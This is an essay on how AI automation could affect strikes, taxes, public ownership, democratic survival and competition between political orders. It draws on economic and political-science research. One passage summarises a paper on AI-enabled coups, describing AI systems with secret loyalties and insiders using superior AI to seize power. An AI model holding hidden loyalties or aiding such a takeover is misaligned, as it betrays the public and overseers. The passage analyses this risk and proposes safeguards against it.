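In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. The six-year contract they ratified the following February raised their pay by about 62 per cent and banned fully automated port equipment. Hollywood's screenwriters accepted more of the technology. After a 148-day strike in 2023, they won a contract that stopped studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, but let writers use it if the studio agreed.

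Both groups won by striking. Voters would still have some power if AI made strikes useless, but they have not yet used that power to stop automation on a large scale. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025. The ban protects therapists' jobs, but lawmakers were also worried about patients.

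Opinion surveys suggest that much broader resistance is possible. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Another survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots could do almost any job and most people had no traditional job. Two-thirds thought this would be mostly bad, and about a fifth mostly good.

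People do not necessarily vote on such worries. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that American counties with more demand for AI workers swung towards the Democrats between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation increase in that demand raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers think that moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a stronger local economy, and that AI jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. However, they measured where companies were hiring people to work with AI, not where AI was putting people out of work, so the result does not show how voters would react to mass unemployment.

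Earlier waves of automation offer a guide to how voters might respond to AI. Antoniades and colleagues report that the spread of industrial robots increased support for the far right and for economic nationalism, but that workers blamed trade and immigration more than machines. Andrew Yang made technological unemployment the centre of his 2020 presidential campaign and won little support. Voters who lose their jobs to AI might therefore vote for tariffs rather than limits on AI, and tariffs could also slow growth.

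### Do autocrats fear unemployment too?

The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer who found a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use the invention because he wanted to keep feeding the poor who did such work. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) retell the story as an early example of a ruler limiting automation to keep the peace.

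In their model, even a government that serves only the owners of capital may want less automation than the market produces. Each company gains from replacing its own workers but ignores that doing so slightly raises the risk of a revolt, in which all owners would lose their capital. The government can reduce this risk by limiting automation, paying workers or repressing them.

Repression costs a largely fixed share of output, because a government needs trained security forces however many jobs machines have taken. The payments that keep workers content have to grow as automation spreads. Suppose repression always costs 8 per cent of output, while the payments cost 3 per cent at first and 15 per cent later. The government will start by paying workers and later switch to repression, and it can then allow more automation than before. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that such a government usually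 ends up relying on repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak.

They also cite cases in which governments responded differently to workers' protests. When Mexican miners protested because they feared losing their jobs, the state repressed them, whereas the American authorities responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. These cases do not show that autocracies generally choose repression.

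China's government seems to worry about unemployment but promotes automation anyway. It stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3 per cent. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man simply because AI had taken over his work. Yet Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. The state can order companies to treat individual workers better without letting workers decide how fast to automate. This may give China an advantage over democracies in adopting AI, but only if it can keep the unemployed from becoming a threat.

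### Who pays when wages stop paying?

Automation could also turn voters against it by eroding the taxes on work that help fund the public services they rely on. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions supplied 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in the average member country in 2023, and personal income tax supplied 23.7 per cent. Taxes on company profits supplied about half as much as either. In a breakdown of income tax for 29 countries, the OECD (2025) found that employees' earnings were the largest source in every one, and supplied at least 60 per cent of the tax in 24. If earnings supplied 60 per cent of income tax in the average country, that share and social security contributions would together provide about 40 per cent of all tax revenue, before counting the sales taxes that workers pay when they spend their wages.

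Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that this source dries up as the labour share falls. In their formula, which *Position* reproduces, the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP, is

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent, but less than 10 per cent when the labour share is 10 per cent.

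That is still a distant prospect. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calculates that the US labour share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 per cent in one year before tax revenue fell at all, and that growth would make up the loss by the following year. The labour share has never fallen nearly that fast for long. ITIF also expects most workers who lose their jobs to AI to find new ones, which would not happen if AI fully substituted for human labour.

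Dynan and colleagues considered a harsher case, in which AI adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. After 30 years, the American economy would be 35 per cent larger than otherwise, and federal debt would be lower by 49 per cent of GDP. If the same people received part of the extra income as wages, debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP, because the government taxes wages more heavily than capital. So even very unequal growth would help the budget if government spending grew more slowly than the economy, as these estimates assume. Voters who had lost their jobs would probably demand the opposite.

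### Could taxes give voters a stake?

A government can try to win voters over by taxing the gains from AI and sharing the money. The Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* reports that OpenAI itself has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and company profits.

Taxing capital could be very costly, however. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, modelled a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain, with the revenue shared equally among all households. In the model, the tax reduces output by 26.9 per cent and average wages by 11.8 per cent, partly because firms adopt less AI. The poorest households still gain, but the average worker ends up worse off even after receiving the payments. Since AI had raised output by 20.7 per cent, the tax would leave output about 12 per cent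 lower than before AI.

The estimate looks too high for today's economy. The tax makes machines 15 per cent more expensive to use. In the textbook model used earlier to estimate the effect of fear of seizure, this lowers output by about 7 per cent when the labour share is two-thirds, and by 24 per cent when it is one-third. But taxing capital therefore does more damage as machines take over the work, which is when governments would need the money most.

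A government can avoid much of the damage by taxing only rents. If a company would build a data centre for a return of 10 per cent but earns 30 per cent, a tax on the extra 20 points still leaves the project worth building. But companies also count on a few very profitable projects to pay for their failures, so a tax office can easily mistake a necessary reward for a rent. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption, which leaves the reward for investing intact. Owners of capital would pay when they spent their profits, but workers would pay too unless the government exempted basic spending or gave some of the money back.

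Token taxes are a narrower version of the same idea. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A 10 per cent token tax would add 10 cents to each dollar a customer spent, and the customer's own country would collect it. *Position* proposes that cloud companies check token counts, since AI companies would have a reason to under-report them. Users could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers. The United States might also retaliate against countries that taxed its companies, as it threatened to do over taxes on digital services.

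The proposal also exempts AI that businesses buy to make other products, so a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but with it the tax would not slow most automation or collect much from the companies doing it.

Redistributing income through an imperfect tax may still be better than stopping automation. Bond and Kremens (2023) conclude that a tax-funded basic income deals with the harm better than deliberately slowing automation. In a scenario from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax high enough to end automation protects the wages of the most exposed workers but lowers total consumption by 15 per cent and the capital stock by 39 per cent.

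But a basic income is expensive. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Many people would also prefer to work. When a survey asked Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work, 39 per cent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent chose a universal payment.

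### Shares instead of payments

Owning capital would change how much automation people want. In the two-household example, the worker household would prefer medium automation to low if it received more than 30 per cent of the capital income instead of 10 per cent. It would then vote for growth in its own interest, without having to trust the owner to keep paying compensation.

A government could buy shares through a public wealth fund, as Norway does with its oil money, or put them into individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages in public shareholding over a tax on profits. A small majority in parliament can cut a tax rate, but selling off the public's shares would be harder. Companies also work hard to avoid taxes but generally want to reward their shareholders.

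If a government borrowed to buy shares, it would lose money if they earned less than the interest on the debt. If it bought only publicly traded shares, it could miss much of the growth, because some AI companies become extremely valuable before they list. Politicians might also use a public fund to reward friendly companies. Holding the shares in individual accounts would make that harder, but people might sell their shares early and lose their stake. Locking the accounts would prevent this, although people might then feel that the shares were not really theirs.

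There is some reason to start redistributing wealth early. In *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labor share* (Jacobs 2025), automation shifts income to rich households, which save more of it. Their savings lower interest rates, which makes further automation cheaper for firms. If wealth becomes more concentrated in this way, the median voter will want less automation, while those who would lose wealth to redistribution will have more money to spend on politics. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a law could require the government to start buying shares if capital's share of income passed a set level.

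### When slowing automation costs nothing

Voters who block a machine do not always make their country poorer, because some automation is wasteful. Suppose an employee costs a company $100,000 a year, of which the government takes about $35,000. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) put the average tax on a single worker earning an average wage in OECD countries at 35.1 per cent of employment costs in 2025. A machine that does the same job for $90,000 saves the company $10,000. But if the employee cannot find other work and would have done the job for $40,000, the country has used $90,000 worth of equipment and energy to replace work it could have had for much less. If the employee soon finds an equally productive job, most of this waste disappears.

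Companies might also automate too much because they ignore how their layoffs reduce each other's sales. The blog Tax Research UK describes a model in which each company saves money by dismissing workers who were also other companies' customers. The model's author thinks a tax on automation could correct this. However, the problem may disappear if workers quickly find better-paid jobs, and a central bank can often make up for weak demand by cutting interest rates.

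Jacobs and Zamparelli find that, under plausible conditions, the market automates more than is best for society. But the market in their model already maximises output, so slowing automation would make the country poorer. Society could still be better off because income would be more evenly spread.

Where taxes cause the waste, a government can address it directly by taxing work less. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing American payroll taxes would make employing people about 15 per cent cheaper. Companies would then keep workers who were cheaper than machines and still automate the jobs that machines did much better. The government would, however, have to find another way to pay for pensions.

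A ban cannot easily separate good automation from bad. The International Transport Forum concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, so the American dockworkers' contract may be sacrificing little productivity for now. But it runs until 2030, and it will also keep out any fully automated equipment that turns out to be much better.

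## Would democracies survive once citizens' labour is not needed?

Established democracies would probably survive for at least some decades after most workers were no longer needed, because they are rich and their citizens already have the vote. But voters can slow automation, or claim a share of what it produces, only if the people in power accept election results. Democracies would be in much greater danger if machines also replaced soldiers, police and officials. Closed countries would be less likely to open up in either case.

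### Two hundred years out of five thousand

In 2021, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries. He first pointed out that nearly all states in history have been dictatorships. Uruk, in what is now Iraq, may have been the first state, and a small class of priests probably ruled it. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries, but places with some popular government tended to lose it as they grew or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Elections in which a large part of the population can vote became common only in the past two hundred years, with a major setback during that time.

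Many trends have lasted that long and then ended. Europeans began hunting witches in large numbers in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted far longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and Christianity and Islam are still widespread. A trend's age alone is therefore weak evidence of whether it will continue, and Garfinkel also looked at why democracy spread when it did.

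He drew on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extend the vote when refusing becomes riskier than agreeing. Voters could break up a landowner's estate and farm the pieces, so landowners had reason to fear them. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained something from the schools voters wanted, and had more to fear from workers in crowded cities and mass armies.

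Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes would do no damage, and machines could put down a revolt. Most people might live on welfare payments, and Garfinkel expects them to demand more redistribution than workers do now. Redistribution would disrupt production less, and the rich could no longer say they had earned their money by working. The rich would also gain nothing from spending on the public's health and education. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and full automation, in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

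He also gave two reasons why automation might help. Machines that counted votes and enforced the law honestly could make democratic institutions harder to subvert, although a dictator could use the same machines to entrench himself. And if AI made the economy enormously productive, the rich might care less about losing half of what they had. This second reason holds only if the value people place on extra money falls fast enough as they get richer. If halving an income hurts just as much at $100 million as at $100,000, growth does not make redistribution more acceptable.

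### What can past trends tell us?

Garfinkel first estimated about an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He lowered the estimate to 65 per cent after readers raised objections.

One reader pointed out that Garfinkel had shown that long trends sometimes reverse but not how often. Nobody in the discussion knew of a data set that would answer this. A rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives a rough idea of what a trend's age implies by itself. If we are observing a trend at a random point in its life, and it has lasted t years so far, the chance that it will last at least x more years is

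t ÷ (t + x)

A trend that is 200 years old has a 17 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years and an 80 per cent chance of lasting another fifty. So democracy's short history is a reason for pessimism about the next millennium but only a weak one for pessimism about the next few decades. Garfinkel thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than when he wrote.

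The rule treats all years alike, which may be wrong if AI brings centuries of change within a few decades. Garfinkel thought that surviving two centuries of rapid change was more impressive than surviving two quiet ones, but that the centuries ahead might also bring rapid change.

How rare democracy has been depends heavily on which societies we count. Counting only states leaves out most of our species' existence, when people lived in small bands. Many anthropologists think these bands made decisions together, and if they are right, dictatorship is the recent exception. (Some researchers now think that prehistoric bands were more unequal than this.) If we count only industrialised countries, democracy has been common. The long historical record can therefore support only a small part of the argument about whether democracies would survive. Most of the argument has to rest on what causes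 democracy and how automation would affect those causes.

### Which causes would automation weaken?

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracies arose and, separately, on why they lasted. The table shows how he expects automation to affect each cause.

| What helped democracy | To arise or to last | Expected effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Both | Continues or speeds up |
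| Greater equality | Arise | May reverse if owners of AI gain most |
| Rulers' need for soldiers and fear of revolt | Arise | Weakens with autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Need for educated workers | Arise | Weakens, though AI specialists are scarce for now |
| Innovation | Last | No clear advantage for democracies |
| Success in war | Last | Weakens as machines replace motivated soldiers |
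| Better use of information | Last | Most likely to disappear |

Of the causes of democracy that von Knebel reviews, only growth looks favourable under automation. The review exaggerates the danger, though, because he concentrated on causes that automation was likely to affect and largely left out others, such as a country's past experience of political competition or having democratic neighbours. The regional waves of democratisation that Acemoglu and colleagues used in their study suggest that neighbours matter a good deal, and automation would not obviously change that.

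Several of the causes in the table may also have been weak to begin with. Von Knebel himself found little connection between civilian gun ownership and democracy, and he points out that an individual factory owner would receive only a small part of the benefit of public schooling. If these were never the main reasons rulers shared power, losing them would matter less. The claim about information relies on Harari's argument for centralised data, which is weak where the task is to find out what people want.

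### Is the danger inequality or being unnecessary?

Elections last only if the losers would rather accept defeat than overthrow the winners. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, treats that choice as a comparison of costs. Suppose taxes under democracy cost the rich 30 a year, while maintaining a dictatorship would cost them 40 in guards, lost trade and the risk of revolt. They would then accept elections. If AI raised their tax bill to 60, or if robot police lowered the cost of dictatorship to 20, they would have reason to end elections.

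Inequality raises the taxes the rich can expect, because poorer voters want more redistribution. Boix argues that inequality made full democracy impossible during early industrialisation, when factories used unskilled workers on low wages. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was about 0.5 or higher in the late nineteenth century. It fell to about 0.3 in the rich countries of the North Atlantic by the mid-twentieth century, as industry came to need more skilled workers and their wages rose. Democracy became secure in those countries at about the same time.

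Boix thought the most likely future was one in which AI replaced everyone except the highly skilled. The main political conflict would then set owners and experts against all other workers. Carvalho is less confident that experts will be safe. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical work, so people could move into jobs that required more thought, but AI is taking over that work too and may leave them no better jobs to move into.

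Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI’s Economic Peril*, add that inequality and weak democracy can reinforce each other. The rich use their money to gain influence, and the governments they influence do less to reduce inequality. Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose AI raises inequality by 10 units, each unit of inequality weakens democracy by 0.5 units, and each unit of lost democracy adds 0.8 units of inequality. Every round of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as large as the one before, so inequality eventually rises by

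10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17

If that product reached 1, inequality would keep rising until something outside the loop stopped it.

Some evidence supports the part of the loop in which wealth leads to political influence. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of all contributions to federal election campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. They once gave about as much as trade unions, but by 2012 they gave four times as much. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital further and given technology companies a stronger interest in influencing their regulators. AI may also increase inequality in other ways. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes British data in which the best-paid workers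 own the most wealth, depend least on wages and have the jobs that AI is most likely to enhance.

The other half of the loop, in which losing democracy raises inequality, is weaker. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not consistently reduce inequality, so losing some democracy might not increase it much. If the 0.8 in the example were close to zero, inequality would rise by little more than the original 10 units. Boix also cites research on all sovereign countries since 1900, which found that inequality made democracies less stable but that a high level of development cancelled the effect. The loop is therefore more dangerous for poor democracies than for rich ones, unless AI raises inequality far beyond anything in the data.

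Carvalho considers that possibility, which he presents as an unlikely catastrophe. A family that owns a car factory pays taxes today when it sells cars, employs people and buys food. It could instead use the factory to make robots that built its houses and grew its food. It would then no longer sell anything or pay wages, so the government would have no transactions to tax. A feudal lord could not withdraw from society like this, because he needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants. Carvalho fears that elites who no longer needed anyone would dismantle public schools, health care and pensions, and might leave the rest of the population to die.

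Such complete independence is hard to imagine without a long transition. Robots need chips and spare parts, whose production depends on suppliers in many countries, and a government can tax land or robots even if their owner never sells anything. Carvalho's other worry could arise much sooner. A student who sees AI outperform most programmers may decide not to learn programming, leaving even fewer people able to compete with it. People could then lose bargaining power faster than AI improves.

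Boix and von Knebel disagree about how easily AI's owners could escape taxes. Boix expects digital assets to move easily between countries, which would make owners more willing to accept democracy, since voters could not take much from them. Von Knebel thinks AI wealth may be tied to computing power and data, as oil wealth is tied to oilfields, which would give owners more reason to resist democracy. Each is right about some assets, because a company can move a patent abroad in a day but cannot move a data centre. But if owners accept democracy only because it cannot tax them, the government could do little for citizens who need its payments to live.

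They also disagree about what the danger is. If machines did all the work and every citizen owned an equal number of shares in them, the arguments of Boix and of Bell and Korinek imply that democracy should be fairly safe, because nobody would be rich enough to fear redistribution or buy the government. Garfinkel's and Carvalho's arguments imply that the citizens would still be vulnerable, because they would produce nothing that someone who took their shares would lose. Both views imply that spreading ownership would help, but whether it would be enough depends on whether anyone could take the shares by force.

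### When fewer people have to obey

Rulers depend on people both to keep the economy running and to carry out orders, and AI could end one dependence before the other. A government might automate its army while the economy still employs millions of nurses and builders, or machines might run the factories while human soldiers still guard parliament.

Suppose a president orders the army to stop parliament from meeting, and the order will work only if twenty commanders cooperate. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty obey is only 12 per cent. If machines reduce the number of people who have to cooperate to two, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so one commander's refusal or obedience can lead others to do the same. Even so, reducing the number of people a plan needs always leaves fewer who can stop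 it by refusing.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group, or even one person, could take advantage of this to seize power in an established democracy. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might be loyal to a leader instead of the law. Some might have secret loyalties. Or a few insiders might have sole access to AI that was much better at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks than anything available to their opponents. According to the paper, the people most likely to attempt a takeover are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

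This would require AI to surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, but not to replace most workers first. A democracy could therefore fall while its economy still needed its people, a possibility that Garfinkel's argument about labour leaves out.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable AI with several institutions. They also want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. This would restore some of the protection that the twenty commanders provided, because a plotter would have to control several systems instead of one. Automation could even improve on human soldiers, who have often obeyed illegal orders, because threats of punishment would not stop a machine built to refuse such orders from refusing.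 But anyone who could change the machine's instructions could remove that refusal, so the protection would depend on who had access to them.

AI also makes everyday repression easier. A dictator rarely knows whether his supporters are sincere, and if he cracks down on the wrong people, he may provoke the revolt he fears. Boix argues that surveillance helps by letting the police arrest a few organisers instead of attacking a crowd. By 2017, China's surveillance network had 176 million cameras. Democracies use similar technology. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 index from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Boix expects strong courts and civic groups to prevent the worst abuses in established democracies. Dictatorships lack these restraints, and he notes that researchers have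 found little evidence that digital technology helps their opponents bring about democracy.

A contrasting worry is that AI will make liberal governments too weak. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) argues that private companies will adopt AI much faster than governments bound by constitutional limits and slow procedures. For example, an American employer could use AI to detect lies in a worker's face, but the constitutional protection against self-incrimination might stop police from doing the same to a suspect. People might come to rely on private organisations for protection and order, and governments might then panic and impose harsh controls. Von Knebel mentions predictions that non-state armed groups will soon have autonomous weapons too.

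Widely available weapons would make it harder for a dictator to crush a revolt, but they could also prevent an elected government from enforcing the law. Better monitoring, by contrast, has strengthened the state in the past. The Foundation for American Innovation cites research showing that the American federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century as railways and telegraphs helped politicians supervise distant officials. AI that monitors officials could also strengthen a modern government, but the danger is that it would monitor everyone else too.

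### How often do rich democracies fall?

Democracies collapsed 69 times between 1800 and 2007, according to Boix. Half of these collapses were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and another third were in countries with incomes between $2,500 and $5,000. None were in countries with incomes above $10,000. He thinks wealth helps democracies survive partly because the rich mind taxes less when they have more to spare, and partly because it has almost eliminated the extreme poverty that used to lead to riots, civil wars and coups.

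This is the best evidence that today's rich democracies will survive, but it comes entirely from economies that needed workers. Countries that grew rich through industry also acquired educated citizens and a large middle class, so the data cannot show whether the wealth or these citizens protected their democracies. With automation, a country could have the wealth without the educated citizens or the middle class.

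Recent events have made the record less reassuring. *Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that scores political systems, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It found that democracy for the average person had fallen back to its 1978 level. The average is weighted by population, so declines in a few large countries can lower it a great deal. But the decline has also reached rich countries. Of the ten countries that the report identifies as newly moving towards autocracy, six are in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

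The United States changed most. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell by nearly a quarter in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy but, as Verfassungsblog explains, still considers its elections free and fair. The country lost strong limits on the executive and protections for individuals.

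American democracy has not collapsed by Boix's standard, which is based on elections. But the growth advantage may depend more on the courts and limits on power that have weakened. Hungary is a harder case for Boix, because V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2018 even though its income was well above $10,000. Hungary might still count as a democracy under other researchers' less demanding definitions, but passing the income threshold no longer looks like a guarantee that democracy will survive.

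Both countries still needed their workers, so AI cannot have caused these declines by making people unnecessary. The declines show that an economy's dependence on its citizens is not enough to preserve limits on a leader's power. Theories that treat labour as democracy's main support therefore probably overstate how safe democracy has been and how much it would lose through automation.

Wealth may also protect a democracy only before it starts to decline. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that richer democracies are less likely to start becoming autocratic but no more likely to recover once they have started. Only about a fifth of democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown. Suppose that a poor democracy has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting to decline, and a rich one has a 0.5 per cent chance. If four-fifths of declines end in breakdown,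 the poor democracy has about a 55 per cent chance of breaking down within fifty years and the rich one about an 18 per cent chance. Once a decline has started, however, both face the same four-in-five chance of breakdown.

### Who would defend the vote?

Pensioners offer some reason for optimism. Most do no paid work and cannot strike, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. Boix thinks elections could protect displaced workers in the same way. If AI put millions of people out of work, parties would compete to help them, a process with no equivalent in dictatorships. This could keep the workers' anger from building up until it threatened democracy.

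But pensioners live in a society where other people work, including their children and the soldiers a government would need to cancel an election. If nobody had any leverage except the vote, citizens' power would depend on whether the government had to respect the result. A court can rule that it must, but judges rely on officials and police to enforce the ruling. Existing rights give citizens an advantage, because anyone who wants to remove those rights has to act first and risk failure. That advantage would shrink as removing them required fewer people's cooperation.

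The owners of AI might also have reasons to defend democracy. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that newly rich people have often supported democracy because they feared losing their property to a ruler more than they feared taxes from voters. The head of an AI company could make the same calculation about a president who might seize the company or give its contracts to a rival. Several competing companies would share an interest in independent courts and in leaders who can lose office.

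This depends on the owners of AI companies staying independent of the government and of each other. Carvalho describes how a few AI companies could absorb their chip and energy suppliers and merge with the security services because AI is so important to national defence. There might then be no owners independent of the government. Kaire (2026) writes in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that the Chinese state already promotes AI companies that share its priorities and disciplines more independent technology entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that the new AI elite could give Xi Jinping another base of support and make him less dependent on older parts of the ruling party.

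Even rival owners might defend only the courts that protect them, as the planters of Barbados did. Competition among elites therefore protects property rights better than it protects universal suffrage, unless some elites need voters as allies.

Voters may stop defending democracy. Acemoglu's *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, argues that liberal democracy was popular because it delivered shared prosperity, good public services and a real say in public affairs. According to the IWB Blog, he thinks it lost support when automation and foreign competition took good jobs from people without degrees, while educated elites turned to cultural and global issues. He proposes a "working-class liberalism" that would put shared prosperity first and encourage AI that makes workers more valuable. For instance, AI could help an electrician find faults in a complicated power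 grid instead of replacing the electrician.

If Acemoglu is right, a democracy could fail long before elites stopped needing workers, because disappointed voters might elect leaders who dismantle its limits on power. This account fits recent events better than one in which the rich abolish elections. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, recommend policies similar to his, including stronger unions and taxes that do not favour machines over people. They accept that governments would need other ways to share income if jobs disappeared. Under full automation, Acemoglu's remedy of better jobs would be unavailable, and a government would have to keep voters' loyalty with payments, public services and a say in decisions. Bell and Korinek also propose public campaign funding and letting citizens decide parts of public budgets, both of which would still work in a country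 without jobs.

### Would closed countries still open?

The number of democracies depends on how often dictatorships open as well as how often democracies close. If a fraction a of dictatorships open each year and a fraction b of democracies close, the democratic share of countries eventually settles at

a ÷ (a + b)

Suppose that each year 2 per cent of dictatorships become democracies and 1 per cent of democracies become dictatorships. Two-thirds of countries will eventually be democratic. If automation then cut the first rate to 0.5 per cent and left the second unchanged, the democratic share would slowly fall to one-third, reaching about half after 46 years. Garfinkel's forecast of fewer people living in democracies could therefore come true without automation making any existing democracy weaker.

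Automation seems more likely to keep autocracies from democratizing than to turn democracies into autocracies. People in autocracies still have to win their rights, often through strikes and mass protests, and AI could make both less effective. Oil windfalls have likewise done most of their political damage in countries that were already autocracies.

Poor countries also risk losing growth that might have helped them become democratic. Boix points out that many countries developed by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers. The owner of a factory run by robots has no need for low wages and may prefer to build it near customers in Europe or North America. Countries that are now industrialising could then stop growing or become poorer, and their middle classes would shrink. If AI made machines very cheap, poor countries could build factories for their own customers instead, but the owners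 would receive most of the income.

Free markets do not reliably open up dictatorships politically, either. Kaire found that repression increased in about half of the autocracies that opened up their economies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal. Party officials and generals feared that a new business class would take their place, so leaders reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. Crackdowns were most likely where these insiders were strong enough to threaten the leader. An AI boom could also lead to repression if it enriched people outside the regime, or it could strengthen the leader if the new fortunes depended on him.

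Dictators will still make mistakes. In Treisman's study, serious errors by rulers helped to bring about most transitions to democracy, and a ruler who receives flattering data may make more of them. But Pinochet had to accept losing his referendum partly because other members of his military government would not help him overturn the result. He might not have needed their help if machines had done their jobs.

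## Does the faster-growing political order displace the others?

Faster growth has helped open societies displace closed ones, but slowly and unreliably. It helped the West outlast the Soviet Union, yet most people still live in closed societies two centuries after the first open ones appeared. AI could make differences in growth matter much more, but the winner might be whichever country got chips and electricity first, whatever its institutions.

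### How growth has changed political orders

A richer country can pay for a larger army, but a small advantage in growth takes a very long time to produce a military advantage. Suppose an open and a closed country start out equally rich. The closed one spends 15 per cent of its output on its army and the open one spends 5 per cent, so the open country needs three times the output to match it. If the open country grows by 2.5 per cent a year and the closed one by 2 per cent, that will take about 225 years. The Allies who defeated Germany and Japan in 1945 had far greater output, and Japan and West Germany became democracies under occupation. But the Allies' output owed a good deal to their size, and they included the Soviet Union, which was not a liberal state.

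Defeat can also make a ruler copy a rival. Austria's emperor Francis I had opposed railways, and when Austria went to war with Prussia under a later emperor in 1866, it had one railway line to the front while Prussia had five. Prussia won within seven weeks, and the next year Austria's emperor accepted a constitution that limited his power. Rulers can choose what they copy, though. After 1868 Japan adopted Western industry and military organisation but left sovereignty with the emperor, and since 1978 China has adopted markets without competitive elections.

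People can also leave. About 2.7 million East Germans, many of them young and well trained, moved to the West between 1949 and 1961, and the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. East Germany ceased to exist less than a year after the Wall opened in November 1989.

The Soviet Union is the main case of a closed order collapsing after it fell behind. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, partly to revive the stagnant economy. In 1989 he declined to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Hardliners tried to remove him in August 1991, but soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

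Slow growth gave Soviet leaders a reason to take risks, but it did not force them to. North Korea's economy did far worse, with a famine in the 1990s, yet the country kept its political system. When the Soviet Union collapsed, only a few of the fifteen countries that replaced it, chiefly the three Baltic states, became lasting liberal democracies.

### Do democracies win more wars?

Reiter recalls in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* that after the Second World War, many people in the West feared a democratic "Athens" would lose to a Soviet "Sparta". Later statistics seemed to show the opposite. Olson, for example, cited a finding that democracies were about twice as likely as dictatorships to win wars.

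*Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam, 1998) tests the two main explanations for democracies' advantage in war against each other. If democracies fight better, perhaps because their soldiers believe in the government, they should win more often whether they attack or defend. If democratic leaders choose their wars more carefully, because defeat could cost them an election and critics can challenge their plans, the advantage should appear mainly in wars they start. Reiter and Stam found some advantage in both kinds of war, but a clearer one in wars the democracies started.

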